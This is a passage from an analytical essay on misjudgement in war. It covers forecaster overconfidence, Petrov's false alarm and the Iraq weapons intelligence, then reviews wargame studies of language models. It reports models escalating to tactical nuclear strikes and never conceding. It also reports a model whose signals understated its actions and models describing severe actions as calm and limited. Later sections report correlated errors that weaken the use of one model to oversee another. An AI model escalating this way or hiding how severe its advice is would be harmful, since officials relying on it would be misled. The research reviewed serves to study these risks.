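In explaining World War I, Fearon emphasises concealment, warnings that nobody could trust and Germany's fear of a stronger Russia. Johnson thinks that all the European powers were overconfident. Jervis asks which errors, if corrected, would have kept the peace. Germany wrongly hoped that Britain would stay neutral, but Jervis suspects that Germany would have gone to war even if it had known that Britain would fight. The mistake that mattered was that everyone expected a short war. Jervis thinks the leaders would probably have made concessions if they had known that it would last four years.

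Jervis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about World War II, that misjudgement made the war worse without causing it. The appeasers misread Hitler completely, but he argues that seeing Hitler clearly would have led Britain and France to fight earlier, when they had the advantage. War would have come anyway because both sides preferred it to the concessions that peace required.

Fearon's account works poorly where leaders misjudge their own side. Ukraine's willingness to fight in 2022 was partly hidden from Russia, but Ukraine's secrets can't explain why Russia misjudged its own supply lines. If disagreements about strength came from secrets, a leader whose rival refused to back down should conclude that the rival was stronger than expected. Fearon concedes that he knows of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way during a crisis. That seems to favour Jervis and Johnson, at least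 on military strength, although leaders often revise their view of whether a rival is willing to fight.

### Scoring political judgement

Researchers can't reliably score a single decision about war, but they can score many smaller judgements by the same kinds of people. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing so in the 1980s. According to WNYC's *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and had analysed more than 82,000 predictions by 2003. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that, for each question, the experts divided 10 points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing its position, keeping it or becoming stronger.

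The experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that simple formulas that extrapolated from the recent past did better than the experts. Experts who drew on many different ideas and changed their minds more readily did better than those who applied one big idea to everything, though Tetlock complains that television producers prefer the latter.

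Most of Tetlock's experts didn't run armies. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of them studying at defence colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, giving 63,130 estimates in total. Most questions were about existing facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, while others asked for forecasts.

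Statements that the officials thought 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When the officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were even worse calibrated on the forecasts, though those questions may have been harder.

Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better. An official who says 90% when the true frequency is 57% scores 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² = 0.354 on average. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. They had some knowledge, because the statements they rated as likelier were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit.

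They also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they came to 110%. An official asked whether a rival is preparing to attack might therefore give too high an answer because of the question's wording.

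Some randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), and nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. Friedman rightly calls this encouraging for such a brief exercise. But these officials still scored worse than if they had answered 50% every time, and nobody tested whether the improvement lasted.

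An official filling in a survey also takes less care than one preparing advice for a prime minister. Mandel and Barnes, whose study Friedman cites, examined 1,514 real forecasts that analysts in the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat had made in their own field, and found them underconfident. Friedman's results are therefore strong evidence about officials' first impressions, which matter most when there is no time for review, but much weaker evidence about what their institutions conclude after review.

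### After a false alarm

A missile warning leaves only minutes. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.99\times 0.00001}{0.99\times 0.00001+0.001\times 0.99999}\approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%. Over 100,000 days, one would expect one attack and about 100 false alarms. A commander who retaliated after every alarm would start roughly a hundred nuclear wars by mistake for each real attack.

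As in medicine, the chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the starting probability. A leader who thinks the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 per day, or about 31% over a year, should put the chance at 50% after the same alarm. People who already expect war will therefore take a false alarm much more seriously.

A second, independent warning system helps a lot. With the same starting probability and error rates, alarms from both systems would raise the chance of an attack to 91%, while an alarm from only the first would leave it at about 1 in 10,000. If sunlight or a software fault could cause errors in both systems at once, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

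On the night of September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre near Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

In interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He had learned to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. All three are good reasons in Bayesian terms. If only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms would show only a few, the small number alone cuts a 1% probability of attack to about 1 in 10,000. But relations with the United States were very bad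 that month, because the Soviet Union had just shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had thought the odds were about even.

The false alarm is well attested. Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, made it public in the 1990s. The evidence for Petrov's thinking is mainly his own account, given years later. The claim that he prevented a nuclear war is disputed. His job was to assess the warning and report it, and he had no authority to launch weapons. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nobody would have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, also doubts that the satellite alarm alone would have led to a launch. Russia had an interest in making its safeguards look strong,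 but Podvig's doubts are harder to dismiss. Petrov's judgement was sound whether or not it prevented a launch.

### The judgement on Iraqi weapons

Governments had months to think before invading Iraq. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate stating that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no militarily significant stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

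The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. It faulted analysts for what it called layering, which meant building new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. If a conclusion depends on four independent assumptions that are each 80% likely, the conclusion is only 41% likely, even though each step looks reasonable.

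Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the whole judgement about Iraq's nuclear programme. The tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that focusing on the single question of whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have increased the analysts' bias towards answering yes. They could have divided the probability among centrifuges, rockets and other uses.

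Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American agencies had almost no direct contact with him. Several agencies repeated the claim, but this added little support because they all relied on him.

A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had made analysts change their conclusions, though it thought they had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged scepticism. The commission had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence.

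Lord Butler's review (2004) found that British assessments of Iraq's weapons were partly an overreaction to earlier mistakes. Western agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and trying not to repeat that error made them more likely to overestimate.

Part of the Iraq case fits Fearon's account. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think that Iraq might still have weapons of mass destruction. Full and honest disclosure could have weakened Iraq against Iran and still failed to convince the United States. Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that even a much better analysis would probably have concluded that Iraq had active weapons programmes, but with less certainty, which would make overconfidence the analysts' worst error.

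Even a correct estimate would not have settled whether to invade. The Chilcot inquiry (2016) found that Britain joined the invasion before it had exhausted the peaceful options, and that ministers had underestimated the consequences despite explicit warnings. Friedman notes that senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed American forces could easily stabilise Iraq. The leaders made at least two large misjudgements, one about the weapons and one about the aftermath. Nobody knows whether they would have stayed out of the war if the agencies had put the chance of finding weapons at 60%.

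### What the avoided nuclear wars show

No false alarm or crisis has led to a nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence of human restraint when the stakes are highest than people sometimes suggest, because if such a war had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count it as a failure.

Suppose there have been five serious false alarms. If people stop 99% of such alarms, there is a 95% chance that all five would end peacefully. If they stop only half, the chance is 3%. Ordinarily, the peaceful record would therefore favour the 99% hypothesis by about 30 to 1. But if any failure would have killed everyone, anyone alive to look at the record would find it peaceful. On one view, the record then favours neither hypothesis, though philosophers disagree about whether to discount evidence this way.

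The peaceful record is worthless as evidence only if nuclear war leaves no survivors. If half of such wars would leave survivors, the record still favours the reliable hypothesis by about 16 to 1, so it is reasonable to take some comfort from it.

Five successes, however, are too few to tell excellent judgement from fairly good judgement. People who stopped only nine in ten false alarms, an intolerable rate with nuclear weapons, would still have a 59% chance of stopping all five.

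It is also unclear how much of the record is due to restraint. Some alarms might not have led to war whatever the person on duty did, and Podvig suspects this was true of Petrov's. In the Cuban missile crisis, both governments eventually drew back, but their own decisions had created the danger. Jervis explains that the missiles surprised the United States partly because it had assumed the Soviet Union knew they would be unacceptable. President Kennedy put the chance of war as high as 50%, although he seems to have meant armed conflict of any kind. A leader who accepts such odds and avoids war has shown restraint at the end of the crisis, but not necessarily good judgement in the decisions that led to it.

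## How language models behave in simulated crises

No language model has led a country through a crisis, so researchers have models play national leaders in wargames, or ask them what a leader should do. The results matter even if no government ever puts a model in command. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But models may still shape the assessments and options those humans receive, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

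Two studies from 2024 started the debate. Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider, who made the critics' case in Foreign Affairs, co-wrote both. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options and its models are long out of date, but it had a human baseline, which most later studies lack.

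### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) compete in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pairing of two different models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

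On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne scored each action between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions.

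The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was wider. A big enough lead ended the game. Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even an alert, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three places higher on the list. The side that had the accident knew the action was accidental, but its opponent did not.

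The table shows how far each model escalated. Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, and the percentages are shares of those 14. Tactical nuclear weapons are those meant for use on the battlefield.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of an all-out strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
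| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won against other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even the mildest, a symbolic gesture of restraint. The most accommodating action any model chose was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned that the rival was about to strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule escalated it to full war. Payne concludes that GPT-5.2 was still keeping to a limit. Its choices fit that reading, but the final warning was one rung below full war, so choosing it carried a 5% to 15% chance of accidental full war. Judged by expected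 loss, that choice is reckless even when no accident follows.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The program prompted models to consider telling their rivals that an escalation had been unintended, but none did. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, which is the kind of misperception Jervis describes in human leaders.

The models' signals could also mislead. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At higher levels, 60% to 70% of its actions were more forceful than its signals. Its rivals failed to adjust, even though each prompt listed Claude's recent moves. Fearon's rational leaders also gain by misleading their rivals, but they usually exaggerate what they are willing to do, whereas Claude understated it.

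### What the 95% figure counts

League and Dawson report that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. In the paper's results section, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made at least a nuclear threat or alert. But Payne later writes that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use and 76% reached threats of an all-out strike, so people who quote 95% for tactical use are quoting Payne correctly.

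The 95% figure may still be slightly too high. Payne counts any action scoring 450 or more as tactical use, but two of those actions are only threats. Models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in some of those games, fewer than 95% of games included a nuclear strike, though the share must still be very large.

It is also a share of games, and each game contained many decisions. Two players made 658 choices over 329 turns. Payne lists 28 choices at or above the tactical level that were followed by another turn, and the last turn of each game could add at most two more, so such choices made up between 4% and 11% of all choices. A small risk per decision adds up over a long crisis. If every choice had an independent 5% chance of being a nuclear strike, a game of average length, with about 31 choices, would have an 80% chance of including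 at least one.

Nuclear use rarely made a rival back down. Payne's own summary for King's College London, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), states that opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, but in the full paper that figure covers every nuclear step, including alerts. For tactical use, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. All three figures are low, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion.

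### Playing against a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve ended on a turn given to the models in advance, and the side with more territory at that point won.

In its six appearances without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level once and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level all eight times and won six. In one deadline game, two countries were competing for mineral deposits that would all go to the side in control on turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

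Claude's play changed much less. With or without a deadline, its most severe action in a typical game was a threat to destroy the rival's major cities.

Payne seems right that a developer who had safety-tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. He suspects, though nobody outside OpenAI can check, that its restraint comes from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat can override it.

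The deadline itself may not have been the cause. The scenarios with deadlines also had more desperate briefings. One told both leaders that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Another said that defeat would mean the leader's imprisonment or execution, and that "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

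GPT-5.2's change of behaviour was not irrational by the standards of the game. Fearon's declining state attacks because it expects to lose everything later, and a player who is behind on the last turn is in a similar position. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint was a failure only because the game measured success in territory. A government might prefer losing a province to fighting a nuclear war.

### Advice on a single decision

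Jensen and colleagues tested models' advice without having them play a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation. The rest were about arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping other states from building them. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five courses of action:

- no escalation
- threatening conventional force
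- using conventional force
- threatening nuclear force
- using nuclear force

The researchers put different countries into the same situation. In some versions, they added sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

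Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, at 1.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Gemini also recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58%), so an average aggression score would hide its tendency towards both extremes.

The models gave different countries different advice in the same crisis. On average across the models, 31% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons when the country was North Korea, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be good strategy, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The extra sentences had less effect. The version that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear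 recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not change it significantly for the other five models.

A model that was cautious on one subject could be uncooperative on another. Nearly every answer advised against building nuclear weapons, but GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with an arms control agreement about 70% of the time.

A list of five options leaves out much of what diplomats do. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Those answers mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example diplomacy backed by pressure. The list therefore probably distorted the results somewhat but did not hide an entirely different approach that the models would have preferred.

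The benchmark has no ground truth and no human baseline, so it cannot show whether the models are more or less aggressive than officials would be. The record of past crises that stopped short of nuclear war is a poor substitute for a human baseline because, as Payne notes, those crises may not have put leaders under enough pressure to abandon their restraint.

### Asking the same question again

A model that recommends a nuclear threat often would not do so again if given the same prompt. Jensen and colleagues found that when a model answered an escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the prompts, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.

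| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, so some of the disagreement could come from the order. Order probably had little effect in the escalation scenarios, because models chose each position between 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position made no difference.

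Asking a model only a few times can give an official a misleading picture of its advice. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in a particular crisis 20% of the time. An official who asks once will probably not learn that it does this, while one who wants support for a threat and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it at least once.

Much of DeepSeek's apparent aggression was noise of this kind, since 78% of its nuclear recommendations came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. Gemini, by contrast, was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often.

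Multiple choice makes agreement easy to count, but real advisers write in sentences. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five older models for open-ended advice to a president in a crisis over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers at a time and used another program to score how much each pair differed in meaning. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To calibrate the scale, they altered ordinary answers to factual questions. Substituting synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging the sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They set 0.25 as the threshold for a difference in substance.

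All five models scored well above that. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. In some pairs of answers, the recommended actions had almost nothing in common.

Even at a temperature of zero, which removes random sampling, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could produce more variation than the sampling had. Two officials who described the same crisis in slightly different words might therefore get different advice, even from a model that had passed a test of consistency on repeated, identical prompts.

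The score measures how different two plans are but not how dangerous they are. A plan to open talks through Singapore and a plan to call a summit would count as inconsistent, though both are peaceful. Jensen and colleagues' finding about mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers is therefore more worrying, and it comes from newer models.

The studies show that one answer from a model is poor evidence of what the model generally recommends, but neither measured how consistent people are.

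### Models and students in the same simulations

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people, though the people were students at American universities. Groups of students played four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group ran a government or another organisation, and in every round it chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models then received the same briefings and menus.

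In the first round, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the students' choices a little over half the time, and Grok 4.1 matched them 25% of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. With three to six options per menu, random choices would match the students' between 17% and 33% of the time, so the second-round results are hardly better than chance.

Solopova and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that models and people diverge as a crisis develops, but the experiment's design suggests simpler explanations. The students learned and discussed the first-round results before choosing again. The models had to write both rounds in a single answer, for every country at once, so they had no results to respond to. The wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement, had only one round, so its absence alone would have lowered the second-round average.

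Low agreement with the students would not show that the models chose badly, because the students were not experts and another group of students might have disagreed with them as often as the models did.

A more useful comparison is the severity of the actions, which the researchers rated on a six-level scale from low to extreme. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The size of the increase varied between models, and the students' increase was somewhere in the middle.

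About a third of the models' explanations appealed mainly to stability and de-escalation, even as their actions became more severe. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described its series of tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". An official who judged the advice by its tone could easily underestimate how severe its recommendations were.

### Where the escalation comes from

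If models escalate because of how developers build them, a government could reduce the danger by choosing or training a better model. If they escalate because of the rules of the games, the experiments are weaker evidence about models, and people might behave the same way under the same rules.

Models differ in how they behave. In one of Payne's scenarios, which tested an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear alert. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, patterns of answers differed significantly between the models in 27 of the 28 possible pairs. Each comparison used the same rules for every model, so the rules cannot explain the differences.

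Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, examine the text that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

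Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation and did not test it, but some other findings fit it. In a sample of the answers Jensen and colleagues collected, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so the models do draw on what states say about themselves. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. Differences between Japanese and English writing about nuclear weapons could explain this, though there could be other reasons.

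The differences between models are harder to explain by the training text, since models presumably learn from many of the same books, but later training may explain them. Panda and Reddie say Payne hypothesized that training on people's ratings makes models escalate. Payne argues nearly the opposite, that this training made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate until the pressure became extreme.

League and Dawson suspect that a simulation's rules affect how models behave in it. They ran a crisis between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its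 own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs had no list of moves and, at first, no set goal, and they cannot say which difference mattered. In their last version, which did set a goal, the models apparently still wrote their own moves, so they did not need a list to escalate. Jensen and colleagues provided a list without telling the models to win, and nuclear use stayed rare. These results suggest that the goal matters more than the list, though answering a single question, as in Jensen and colleagues' study, is a very different task from playing a game of many turns.

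Payne's rules encouraged escalation. A player gained territory by acting more forcefully than its rival, and threats of an all-out strike counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Fearon's argument that two states should prefer a deal to war depends on war destroying something that both could have kept. Payne's models lost forces in the fighting, but territory decided who won, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so no settlement could leave both better off. Every game had a winner, even those that reached full nuclear war. It is therefore not very surprising that no model made a concession.

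GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the benchmark, so its results can be roughly compared. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers. At a rate of exactly 2%, it would have chosen nuclear use at least once in about 35% of Payne's games without a deadline and 20% of the shorter games with one. It actually reached the level of nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline, which is close to the benchmark-based estimate, and in all eight with one, though some of those eight may have involved only threats. The gap in the deadline games is still large and the model was the same, so the scenario must explain much of it.

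The wording of a scenario also mattered in a less violent dispute. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a conflict over Greenland. Military threats, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance counted as escalation. These made up 10.7% of actions with the standard prompt and 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. All eight models escalated more with the second prompt, but the increase was very small for Claude Opus 4.7 and large for Kimi K2.6.

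With a prompt that emphasised international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, the rate was 10.9%. Adl and Williams argue that legal language can offset the effect of the coercion prompt, but these figures do not show that. The legal prompt replaced the coercion prompt, and the rate was no lower than with the standard prompt. A better test would combine the legal and coercion prompts.

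Adl and Williams classify 317 of their 2,572 English-language games as the output of a stand-in program instead of a real model, and they could not classify another 70. The percentages above appear to include these 387 games, because the 77,137 actions in the sample equal 2,572 games of 30 actions each, minus 23 excluded actions. The direction of the main effect is probably right, but the exact figures are unreliable.

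On balance, the situation and the goal seem to matter most to whether a model escalates at all, while the choice of model affects how readily it escalates and how far. The training text plausibly plays a role too, but this is still a guess.

Finding that goals are the main cause would be little comfort, because an official who asks a model for advice in a crisis will usually state a goal. If an instruction to settle a dispute on favourable terms is enough to make models use nuclear weapons, they are dangerous advisers in the situations where officials would consult them. Human players might respond to that instruction in the same way, but League and Dawson gave it only to models.

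## Whether models make different kinds of error from people

When Khlaaf and Myers West call AI's failures "distinctly and unpredictably different" from people's, they could mean several things, because an error can be different in several ways:

- It may have a different cause. A doctor who has worked all night and a model that gives too much weight to the first line of the notes could both send home the same patient with a blood clot.
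- It may fall on different cases. Two advisers who each misjudge 50 patients in 1,000 may misjudge the same 50, or have none in common.
- It may get past the usual checks. Hospitals and ministries designed their second opinions and committees to catch the mistakes that people make.

The cause of an error affects where the next one will occur and what would prevent it. Sleep, for example, helps the doctor but not the model. A different cause does not in itself make an error more dangerous, since the patient with the clot is equally ill either way.

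The causes of error clearly differ. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors. Doctors also give too much weight to diagnoses they have met recently. Language models invent content, go along with unsafe assumptions in a question, and become more or less accurate when the same clinical facts are reordered. Both doctors and models can fixate on a first impression, but as Amoei and colleagues point out, this does not mean they fail on the same patients. Only a comparison on the same cases can show whether they do.

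### Correlated errors

Suppose a hospital asks five judges whether to scan a patient and follows the majority. Each judge is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong at once:

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+5(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx 0.0086$$

If five judges each err independently in 10% of cases, their majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases. Five copies of one model that always err together give a wrong majority in 10% of cases, so voting does not reduce their error rate. Unanimity among the copies is even more misleading, because they always agree and are still wrong one time in ten, whereas five independent judges who all agree are wrong about once in 59,000 times.

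Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher among models from the same company, and also among accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. Across 130 models, it also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

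This matters when one model checks another. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model graded written answers from a small Qwen model and a large Llama model. It passed 71% of the small Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the correct answers were known, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. The large Qwen model therefore overestimated both models and ranked the less accurate one higher.

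Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. A tempting wrong option attracts students as well as models, and a mistake in the answer key would cause every good model to be marked wrong for the same answer. Neither study gave people the same multiple-choice questions.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a differently built judge would make different mistakes. They used two "decision models", which assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. They took the 84 errors each had made most confidently when rating essays, dialogues and other texts, and compared them with three language models' answers on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as the first decision model 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the second, the figures were 86.5%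 and 47.9%. Some of these may not be real errors. Of the first model's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed.

### What a panel of models is worth

A standard formula converts the correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth

$$k_{\text{effective}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

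Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The models' unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time.

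Some cases are hard, and errors on them will overlap even without a common cause. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the items by how much 100 people had disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. But people and models may find different items hard. Some cases do seem to be hard for both. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems all got the leading diagnosis wrong in 8 of 150 cases, and in 7 of those 8, every physician who answered was wrong too.

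Buying the second opinion from another developer helps less than one might expect. If two advisers have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the chance that both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each adviser's error rate to 7% would reduce that chance more, to 2.8%. In the experiment, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family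 and 8.9% when they did not. With another method of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Weighting the models can work better. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) combined probability estimates from 15 models, using 160 past questions to set each model's weight. On 94 newer questions, the weighted forecast was more accurate than every individual model but less accurate than a prediction market. Hospitals have the past questions with known answers needed to set such weights, but war cabinets don't.

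### Are people's errors any more independent?

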